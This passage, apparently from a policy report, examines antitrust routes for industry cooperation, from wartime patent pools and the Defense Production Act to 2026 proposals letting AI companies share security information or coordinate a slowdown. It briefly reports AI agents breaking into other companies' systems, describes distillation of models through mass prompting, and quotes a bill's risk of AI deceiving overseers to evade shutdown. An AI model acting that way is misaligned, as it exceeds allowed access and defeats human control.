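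The government cannot use Section 708 to compel a company to join an agreement. Under Title I of the Act, it can require a company to accept its orders and fill them before anyone else's. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic in 2026. But Title I is not an obvious tool for making a company teach a rival how to produce its products. The original Act also included a power to requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let this expire in 1953. The Act therefore gives an official organizing a voluntary agreement no close equivalent to the 1917 threat to condemn the aircraft patents.

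### Whether the Act is in force

The Defense Production Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but most of it is due to expire on 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a temporary funding bill, postponed the expiry from 30 September. The president signed the bill in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The government is still using the Act's compulsory powers. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on 4 December, sets up procedures for priority orders under Title I.

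Section 708 is one of four provisions without an expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). If Congress does nothing by 11 December, the government will lose its power to issue new priority orders but can still approve voluntary agreements. Much of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, while the Energy Department was preparing the agreement described below.

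A House bill would extend the expiring parts until September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but that nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August.

### The nuclear fuel consortium

The fullest current use of section 708 is a group of companies that make or use nuclear fuel. American reactors rely heavily on enriched uranium from abroad, although the United States built the world's first large enrichment plants for the Manhattan Project. Rebuilding the industry requires several kinds of company to coordinate, because an enrichment company needs customers before it builds a plant, and a reactor owner cannot plan around fuel from a plant that may never open.

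In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14302, which told the Secretary of Energy to seek voluntary agreements with domestic nuclear companies. The Energy Department announced a nuclear fuel consortium on 22 August. Nuclear News' *DOE-NE’s newest fuel consortium includes defense from antitrust laws* (2025) reported that the department presented the defense against antitrust laws as one of the consortium's attractions. The department published a draft agreement on 17 November and gave the public one week to comment, according to its *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment* (2025). On 19 December the Justice Department published a notice about the first version of the agreement.

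The Energy Department then revised the agreement and grouped the stages of fuel production into three plans of action, each with its own committee. On 17 April 2026, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, found that the plans met the legal test. The Federal Register (2026) published the finding on 23 April, 11 months after the executive order, and the plans could then take effect.

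| Committee | Subcommittees |
|---|---|
| **Material Sufficiency** | Mining and milling; conversion; enrichment |
| **Market-Integrated Fuel Utilization** | Fabrication and deconversion; recycling and reprocessing; reactors |
| **Human Mobilization** | Workforce development; supply chain; economics and finance |

Members may discuss how to secure enough capacity at each of these stages and how to manage spent fuel. The executive order also called for companies to buy enriched uranium cooperatively. Joint buying can help a new enrichment plant by giving it one large, dependable order, but it carries an antitrust risk, because customers who buy together can force down the price, as critics of the aircraft pool say the government did in 1917. The economics and finance subcommittee will probably need the closest supervision, because its subject is close to the costs and prices that competitors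 normally must not discuss.

In a press release on the approval, the Justice Department calls the protection a "limited antitrust defense" and says it will lead the monitoring, together with the FTC and the Department of Energy. On the day the finding appeared, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a campaign called "3 by 33" to secure the fuel supply. The approval allows companies to plan together, but it does not pay for a plant or require anyone to build one. In the rubber program, the government both gave companies legal clearance and paid for their factories.

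### Oil, ships and the pandemic

Earlier agreements mostly dealt with supplies that the government might suddenly need. In 1951, after Iran nationalized its oil industry and its exports stopped, American oil companies used a voluntary agreement to plan how to replace the lost oil. At the time, the FTC was investigating several of the same companies as members of an international cartel. Since 1997, shipping companies have committed ships for military use in advance and planned routes and cargoes together under a standing agreement with the government.

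The procedure can be slow in an emergency, as it was during the pandemic. On 27 March 2020, when hospitals were short of masks and ventilators, President Trump delegated the section 708 authority to the health and homeland security secretaries. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) voluntary agreement on medical supplies took effect on 17 August, almost five months later. The first plan of action, for protective equipment, did not follow until 7 December. FEMA completed four more plans in May 2021, for test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases, and a sixth that October, for transport and supply chains.

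The agreement was also meant for later waves and future pandemics, so these dates do not prove that section 708 failed. But during the worst shortages the government had to rely on other powers. Mehra notes that Trump used Title I to direct General Motors, General Electric and other companies to make ventilators.

### Joint research and review letters

Companies that want to cooperate without a presidential finding have two main alternatives. The first is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress passed it for joint research in 1984, when American companies feared Japanese competition, and extended it to joint production in 1993. It protects companies in two ways:

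- **Rule of reason.** A court must judge the joint research or production by this standard and cannot treat it as illegal per se.
- **Lower damages.** If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. A venture that caused $100 million in losses would owe $100 million plus interest and legal costs, whereas ordinary antitrust law would triple the damages to $300 million.

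No official has to approve the venture, so companies can start work immediately. But they get less protection than under section 708, because the government can still sue and a court can still find the venture illegal. The law also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the venture does not reasonably need, as well as most agreements on marketing. For joint production, the main plants must be in the United States.

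The second alternative is a business review letter, a peacetime counterpart to Jackson's wartime clearances. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which replies with a letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. In 1997 the Justice Department used such a letter to tell the owners of a patent pool for MPEG-2, a standard for compressing digital video, that it did not intend to sue. The pool had an independent expert check that each patent was essential to the standard, which reduced the risk that members would combine competing patents.

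Like the clearances of 1941, a review letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and the department can change its mind. An answer usually takes several months, but officials can move much faster if they want to. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Eleven days later, on 4 April, the Justice Department cleared five medical distributors to work with FEMA on getting supplies to hospitals. By then the government had only just started the process that led to the voluntary agreement.

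| Route | What it protects | Approval needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 708** | A defense in federal and state antitrust cases, if the company stayed within the plan | President, responsible agency and Attorney General | More than 8 months to the first pandemic plan; 11 months for nuclear fuel |
| **Cooperative research statute** | Rule of reason; actual damages instead of triple | None, but companies must give notice to limit damages | Immediate; 90 days to give notice |
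| **Review letter** | A statement that the agency does not currently intend to sue | Justice Department or FTC | Usually several months; days in the 2020 emergency |

The cooperative research statute may be enough for an agreement to share research, since the companies do not need to discuss prices or divide customers. Section 708 is more useful when the government wants rivals to do something close to what antitrust law forbids, such as deciding together who will produce what.

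Congress has also exempted some kinds of information sharing from antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets competitors exchange data on cyber threats and defenses. It too is due to expire on 11 December 2026, under the same temporary funding law that extended the Defense Production Act.

Companies also used to have broader guidance. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published joint guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which acknowledged that it could benefit consumers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that this remained their joint position until 2024. The agencies withdrew the guidelines that December, which gave companies another reason to ask for a letter before working with a rival.

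## 2023–2026: Attempts to make AI companies cooperate

When the agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, the leading AI companies already had an organization for working together. In July 2023 seven of them had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and eight more companies did the same in September, according to the White House (2023). Four of the first seven, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta have since joined. *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists among the Forum's aims safety research, best practices and exchanging information with lawmakers, academics and the rest of the industry. The listed aims do not include sharing models, computing capacity or staff.

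OpenAI had made a bolder promise on its own in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the terms left to case-by-case agreements. The charter did not name anyone to decide whether a rival qualified, so in practice OpenAI would be judging its own competitors.

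### Forecasts of a national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI companies might more or less voluntarily join a venture with the government and the big cloud providers, and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He did not expect the government to seize the companies.

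That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies and to give AI the highest priority for scarce supplies. It did not ask rival companies to exchange anything, and in that respect its proposal resembled the original Manhattan Project.

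In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), by contrast, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis thought a complete takeover unlikely. They expected the government to gain control gradually through many smaller measures, such as security rules, export controls and conditions in its contracts.

So far, the events of 2026 fit their forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, though his dates have not yet passed. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026), these uses were central to the standoff, and Senator Adam Schiff of California was writing a bill to limit both. Instead of carrying out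 its threat, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court. The dispute was over how the government could use one company's product, and a Pentagon victory would not have given rivals access to Anthropic's technology.

In June the government used export controls against two Anthropic models for 18 days. An executive order that month called for companies to let officials examine new models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework for such reviews. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders could not see which models it covered. These measures all governed the relationship between the state and a company, and did not require the companies to work with one another.

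### Project Glasswing and distillation

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model Mythos from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected partners early access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Its list of partners included Google and Microsoft, which offer competing models. They could use Mythos but did not receive its weights, and Anthropic set the terms.

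A limited release also makes a model harder to copy through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends another model a very large number of prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It does not need the original model's weights. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that Chinese developers were doing this on an industrial scale. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) cites public reports of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and millions of exchanges.

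Each company sees only the accounts on its own service. A Chinese developer could spread its prompts across three American companies and keep its traffic at each low enough to look normal. The companies might recognize the pattern only by comparing records. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts, which are coded so that the companies can match them without reading them.

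The Forum's members had not gone that far. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified in 2026 that they had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He estimated that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes the testimony, explains why company lawyers are so careful. Engineers who find a dangerous flaw may need to call a competitor the same day, long before a review letter could arrive. The article recommends a bill that its writers had helped to shape.

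Meserole's testimony is good evidence that antitrust law affected the companies' behavior, because it identifies a specific discussion that did not happen. But he was speaking for companies that would benefit from an exemption. Just Security also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may keep the companies from cooperating, and that current law presumably allows some exchange of security information. Standard Oil likewise cited antitrust law when it dropped its plan for a joint rubber company in 1940, and it is no easier now than it was then to tell how much of the companies' reluctance comes from the law.

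The legal risk is greater if companies agree to hold back products. If three of them have models of similar ability and only two restrict access, a Chinese developer can still distill the third, so the policy works only if all three take part. A court could treat their agreement as a limit on output, which may be illegal per se. Even under the rule of reason, public safety arguments have not done well.

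### The Schiff–Banks bill

On 23 July 2026 Schiff and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill to protect both kinds of cooperation. Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* begins by defining six risks. An AI system presents a covered risk if it has the potential to do any of the following:

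1. Fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or be developed by one of them, in a way that poses a significant threat to national security. Theft and distillation both count.
2. Substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. Disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant impact on security or public health.
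4. Substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down, for instance by deceiving them.
5. Improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
6. Be open to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the first five or that benefits one of the four countries.

Companies could exchange information or "assistance" to deal with a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel, so one company could lend another its engineers and chips to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Of the recent proposals, this comes closest to wartime pooling, but its purpose is narrower. The companies would have to act in good faith and exclusively for security, with at most an "insubstantial part" of the work serving another purpose. A company that received help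 would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it. Those controls could be hard to enforce, because an engineer who studies a rival's model to make it safer also learns something about how to build one.

Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, stating the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval or have to wait for an answer, whereas under section 708 of the Defense Production Act the Attorney General has to approve every plan of action. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn of the agreement.

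**Prohibited conduct.** The bill's clause on sharing does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The sponsors' press release describes this as a general safeguard, but the text does not apply it to delays. Companies that agreed to a delay would still have to show that reducing risk was their exclusive purpose, so they could not use the clause on delays to protect a hidden deal on prices. The drafters may have treated delays separately because an agreement among competitors to hold back a product resembles some of the prohibited conduct.

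If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had met the conditions, by the usual civil standard of more likely than not. Customers and competitors could still sue over anything the exemption did not cover.

**Injunctions.** The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law. A company could lose even after proving its good faith, if the Attorney General showed that its actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. This is a sensible precaution against a harmful agreement, but a hostile administration could also use it to argue that a pause by American companies would help China develop dangerous AI, which is itself a covered risk, although it would have to convince a judge.

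The bill would not require anyone to cooperate or pay for any joint work. It resembles the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects exchanges about ordinary cyber threats. According to Just Security, that law may not have changed much about what companies could legally do, but it made them far more certain about what was legal. The new bill would probably do the same for exchanges about distillation. Its delay clause would go further by protecting agreements that courts might otherwise rule illegal.

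The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage, and their press release did not mention agreed delays. The release quoted supporters ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to Encode AI, an AI safety group. Google, the only frontier AI company quoted, welcomed clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards. Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division, acknowledged that sharing among rivals can threaten competition but thought the bill kept that danger small.

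### The attempt to use the defense bill

The sponsors had first tried to attach the exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the amendment they submitted on 13 July, ten days before they introduced the separate bill. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which meant senators could consider it later.

The later bill is similar to the amendment but changes the delay clause. The amendment protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay. The bill protects companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay, so it more clearly covers the agreement itself. It also moves the threat from China and the other three countries to first in the list of risks, up from fifth, and names distillation in that entry.

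*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 17 September 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation at one stage of the negotiations earlier that year. By September, a public argument over slowing AI had made the effort far more significant.

### The call for a slowdown

In June, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that can design and build its successor without human help. The essay raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. In a separate essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that government policy was at least a year behind the technology and announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier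 models.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) named Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but it loses customers if it slows down alone and can gain by continuing if its rivals slow down. Without a way to bind one another to slow down, they all keep going.

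In the second week of September, Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown and for an exemption that would let competitors arrange it. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, also asked the industry to slow down. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also named Google's leaders as supporters.

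President Trump rejected the idea within days. *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News) quotes him as writing that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". He also called the campaign a conspiracy that would benefit China. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described the slowdown as an American strategy to contain China, and that European governments ruled out halting AI.

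FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the economic objection on 15 September, stressing that it was his personal opinion. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulations can keep out new competitors that cannot afford to comply, and an exemption would let the remaining companies stop competing with one another. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the same objection from the administration. "Moat" is business jargon for an advantage that protects a company from competition.

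Ferguson's concern is reasonable. A joint slowdown would spare the leading companies some of the cost of racing and could preserve their lead over newcomers. The pools the government approved in 1917 and 1941 also helped companies produce more airplanes and rubber, whereas the slowdown the AI companies were asking for would limit production, which is especially suspect under antitrust law.

His objection is weaker against a narrow exemption, such as one for comparing lists of fraudulent accounts, which gives companies no obvious power over prices. The objection also doesn't address the companies' main argument, that none of them can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September without an exemption. This showed that a company could hold back one model by itself, but not that it could survive being behind its competitors for a year.

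### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with six company leaders: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

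Under the accord, each company would set up controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they worked, and have a committee of its board review the findings, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

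Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He was considering a board of about ten people to oversee it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed and summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

The accord's defenders could point out that it got six competitors to accept the same basic duties and left room to make them law later. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw it as a balance between regulation and freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that companies should be trusted so much to police themselves. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wanted legal liability, regulation and a change to the AI race itself.

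The accord was a weak way to make the companies cooperate. Its reported terms gave each company duties to carry out on its own, none of which involved sharing staff, computing capacity or information with the others. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. Amodei, who had asked for an agreed slowdown less than three weeks earlier, stood with Trump and said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

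### Where matters stood in December 2026

The government and the companies followed up on parts of the accord. On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to a Washington Examiner report that month. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Sharing an assessor could help companies adopt similar safety methods, but it does not give them access to each other's work.

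Congress does not appear to have passed the Schiff–Banks bill or any other antitrust exemption for AI companies by 5 December. The companies can still use the older routes, but a voluntary agreement under section 708 would need a finding from Trump, who has opposed the slowdown that the companies most wanted to coordinate.

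## Which conditions made wartime pooling work

The wartime programs are good precedents only if they succeeded, and success can mean several things. The aircraft makers signed their agreement about six months after the Army and Navy raised the patent problem, but they delivered their airplanes late. The rubber companies produced huge amounts of GR-S but invented little.

### Four measures of success

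- **Agreement:** Did the companies agree to terms for working together, and how quickly?
- **Output:** Did they deliver what the government needed in time?
- **Invention:** Did the arrangement lead to something substantially new, beyond a better version of an existing product?
- **Exit:** Did the arrangement end once it had served its purpose, with clear ownership of the patents and plants?

| | Aircraft pool | Synthetic rubber | Atomic bomb |
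|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | Yes, in about six months | Yes, after almost two years of failed attempts | Yes with the Army, but hardly any among rivals |
| **Output** | Weak; combat airplanes came late | Half the planned amount in 1943, plentiful from 1944 | Strong; in time for use in 1945 |
| **Invention** | Disputed; the pool probably made little difference | Weak; mostly improvements to GR-S | Strong, but rivals shared little of the work |
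| **Exit** | Poor; an antitrust suit ended the pool 57 years after the war | Slow; the government sold most plants ten years after the war | Mixed; DuPont left in 1946, but the contractor system stayed |

No program did well on all four measures. The bomb project did best on output and invention, but its contractors pooled the least, so it is poor evidence that rivals work well together.

### What got the companies to sign

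**A shared and visible threat.** The rubber companies provide the best evidence that a threat matters. Standard Oil failed twice in 1940 to bring the tire makers into a joint arrangement, yet twelve days after Pearl Harbor all five companies agreed to one. Two other conditions were already partly in place: the Justice Department had been offering to clear joint plans since April 1941, and the government had agreed in May to pay for the plants. Neither step had produced a pool, which suggests that the attack was decisive. But the Attorney General also approved this particular pool on the day of the agreement, so his approval may have contributed.

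A threat can also make bargaining harder. When the United States entered World War I, the royalties that Wright-Martin stood to collect rose fivefold, and the talks among the aircraft makers broke down for a time.

**A settled price for patents.** Each program settled who would pay for patents. Before that, the aircraft and rubber companies were suing or threatening one another. The price was itself part of the agreement, so the fact that it was settled explains less than how the government got everyone to accept it. The government capped royalties in aircraft, and in rubber it paid a low flat rate or nothing.

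The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) often used patents to win companies' cooperation. It generally gave up patent rights to industrial contractors but kept them in sensitive fields such as atomic energy (Gross and Sampat, 2021, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*).

**A credible legal threat helped but was not essential.** Only the aircraft makers faced a serious threat that the government would take their patents. The rubber companies and DuPont agreed without one. The threat was most useful against an owner like Wright-Martin, which had a patent everyone needed and would earn more by charging for it than by sharing it. Condemnation also works better on patents than on know-how, because the government can take a patent without its owner's help.

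**Protection from antitrust suits.** This protection probably matters more when rivals own a business together than when they only license patents to each other. The aircraft makers signed their patent license in July 1917, almost three months before the Attorney General advised that it was legal. In 1940, however, Standard Oil cited antitrust law when it gave up its plan for a rubber company that it would have owned jointly with rivals. The bomb contractors hardly needed protection because they made so few agreements with one another.

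### What got the goods made

**The government paid for plants and covered risk.** The rubber companies pooled their patents within two weeks of Pearl Harbor, but no large butadiene plant opened until 1943, partly because the government had been slow to pay for the plants. DuPont would not have taken on the plutonium work without a government indemnity. For ordinary research, Gross and Sampat (2021) find in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* that the OSRD paid generously for overhead, so that organizations could afford to lend their best people.

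Congress provided about $1.5 billion for aircraft, but the factories still lacked suitable wood, skilled workers and complete drawings. The patent pool had removed the risk of lawsuits among its members, but these shortages still delayed production in 1918.

**Tasks that fit together.** The companies' tasks fit together much better in the bomb project than in the aircraft program. Each large bomb contractor had its own part of the work and needed the others to finish theirs. In the aircraft program, only one company had a sample of the DH-4 bomber. The Liberty engine went better because it suited the car makers' existing skills. The rubber program was in between, because its oil, chemical and tire companies handled successive stages of production, but the late butadiene plants held up the tire companies.

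**A known product** was more important for sharing among rivals than for a project's success. Once the rubber companies had agreed on one recipe for GR-S, an improvement at one plant could help all the others. The bomb contractors succeeded without a known product, but only because the government could afford several methods at once.

**A single buyer.** The government bought all the GR-S and bomb material, and most of the wartime airplanes. Companies therefore had much less reason than usual to worry that they would lose customers by helping a rival. All three programs had a dominant buyer during the war, so we cannot tell from them whether pooling would have failed without one.

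### Improvement, invention and the end of the agreement

According to Morris, the founders of the rubber research program thought that companies, universities and the government would make the most progress by working together. They were right about the wartime effort to make GR-S more uniform, but most major later advances came from outside the program. A company in the program gained little from developing a better rubber, because the government kept the savings and rivals learned the method.

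The single buyer cannot be the whole explanation, since the bomb project also had one and was highly inventive. A likely difference is that the rubber companies could satisfy the government with a recipe they already had, whereas the bomb contractors had to solve new problems before they could deliver anything.

**A promised end.** DuPont said from the beginning that it would leave atomic work after the war, and it did. The aircraft agreement limited the royalties of Wright-Martin and Curtiss but set no date for ending the exchange of patents, which continued until 1975. The rubber program had no fixed date for selling its plants, and the Korean War then delayed the sale. Companies in both programs still signed and produced, so the lack of a promised end seems to have affected only when the arrangements ended. Expecting a sale also appears to have led the rubber companies to hold back ideas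 after 1945, because they hoped to profit from them once they owned the plants.

The table shows which program met each condition and whether things went wrong where it was missing.

| Condition | Aircraft pool | Synthetic rubber | Atomic bomb | Did its absence go with failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared, visible threat** | Yes | From December 1941 | Yes | Yes; the rubber companies did not pool before Pearl Harbor |
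| **Single buyer** | Mostly, during the war | Yes | Yes | Unknown; every program had one in wartime |
| **Known product** | Partly; drawings were missing | Yes | No | Not in the bomb project |
| **State payment for plants and risk** | Partly; companies owned their factories | In full from May 1941 | Yes | Yes; rubber plants came late |
| **Credible legal threat** | Yes | Weak | No | No |
| **Protection from antitrust suits** | Only after signing | Yes | Hardly needed | Perhaps for rubber in 1940; not for aircraft |
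| **Settled price for patents** | From July 1917 | From December 1941 | Mostly; the government controlled most new patents | Yes, but the price was part of the agreement |
| **Tasks that fit together** | Patents did; production often did not | Mostly | Yes | Yes; aircraft output was weak |
| **Promised end** | No | Partly | For DuPont | Only for the exit |

### Penicillin

Drug companies also shared knowledge during World War II, under somewhat different conditions. British scientists brought the penicillin mold to the United States in the summer of 1941, hoping that American companies could produce the drug in quantity. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* describes a meeting of officials and companies in October and a more decisive one in December, ten days after Pearl Harbor. The timing resembles that of the rubber agreement, but at the second meeting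 the companies also learned that a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, had raised the yield tenfold by feeding the mold corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling. George Merck, who had doubted that companies could make enough penicillin, said that industry could do it if the result held up.

At first the companies promised to share very little. Each would do its own research and report to a government committee, which needed the company's permission to pass anything on. Merck and Squibb made a closer agreement of their own in February 1942. The American Chemical Society's account implies that Pfizer joined them in September 1942, but a Merck executive's letter in the Wellcome Collection's *MRC/IC(P)/TRC Collaboration* (1943) dates the formal three-way agreement to 30 September 1943.

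The War Production Board took charge in 1943. It considered more than 175 companies, chose about 20, gave them priority for materials and controlled the distribution of everything they made. According to Garrison (2021), in *Ensuring that intellectual property rights aren't a barrier to scaling-up*, it also asked them to share their manufacturing know-how for free. Merck, Pfizer and Squibb were reluctant to share everything, but the whole group got access to the productive strains of mold and the techniques for using them. Output grew more than 300-fold in two years:

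| Year | US penicillin output (billion units) |
|---|---|
| **1943** | 21 |
| **1944** | 1,663 |
| **1945** | More than 6,800 |

Penicillin weakens the case that pooling generally required state payment. Thirteen companies built their penicillin plants at their own expense, four relied fully on government aid and two combined both, according to Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*. The companies could expect a large civilian market for penicillin, whereas the synthetic rubber GR-S faced competition from natural rubber after the war. Protection from antitrust law also came late, in either December 1943 or June 1944 according to the accounts Swann compares. According to one of these accounts, antitrust law never really threatened the work.

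Patents did not hinder the production of penicillin from mold. Oxford University had chosen not to patent penicillin, and Garrison reports that the government's policy was to license its own improvements without royalties. The British and American governments negotiated a complicated agreement on patents for synthetic penicillin, which would be made without mold, but they never used it because the joint search for a practical method failed during the war. As with rubber, the companies improved a known process together but did not create the new one they wanted, although the problem was so hard that working separately might not have helped. After the war, the companies stopped sharing and began to build up their own patents.

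### SEMATECH

SEMATECH is a useful comparison because it operated in peacetime and its members had no single customer. Fourteen American chipmakers formed this research consortium in 1987–88, after Japan overtook the United States in semiconductor production. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a review by Congress's audit agency, reports that the members ran the consortium and paid at least half of its roughly $200 million annual budget, with the Defense Department paying the rest. About 60 percent of the technical staff were employees on loan from member companies, usually for two years.

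The government did not threaten to take anyone's patents, but a 1984 law had already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. SEMATECH's members took longer to trust each other. In the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, William Spencer, its chairman emeritus, recalls an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". Members later discovered that they had been guarding similar secrets and working separately on the same problems.

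Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, use a simple model to show why rivals might join such a consortium. Suppose *N* companies split a joint research budget *S* equally, and each dollar of joint research is worth *β* dollars of a company's own research. A member pays *S*/*N* and receives research worth *βS*, so it gains if *β* is greater than 1/*N*. With 14 members, a dollar of joint research need only be worth a little more than 7 cents to each of them. In this model, a member also cuts its own research by *βS* because the joint work replaces it. They did find that membership seemed to reduce companies' research spending somewhat, but they warn that this does not settle whether the consortium deserved a subsidy.

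SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, mainly on a factory for developing better manufacturing methods. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, conclude that its original aims were hard to achieve. In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, whose survival was in doubt. SEMATECH then prioritized helping these suppliers, and by 1991 about 48 percent of its budget supported outside research. Helping suppliers probably suited rival members better, because they could all use improved machines while keeping their own production methods secret.

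By the mid-1990s the United States had regained its lead in semiconductors. Spencer gave SEMATECH some of the credit but also mentioned tariffs, exchange rates and new technology. A better sign of its value is that members continued to fund it after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than they had before. The exit from public funding went well even though GAO had complained in 1992 that nobody had decided when that funding should stop. SEMATECH suggests that commercial danger can be enough to bring rivals together for research, at least with a subsidy and limited aims. It does not show that they would share their most valuable technology or let the government assign them work.

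### The limits of comparing three cases

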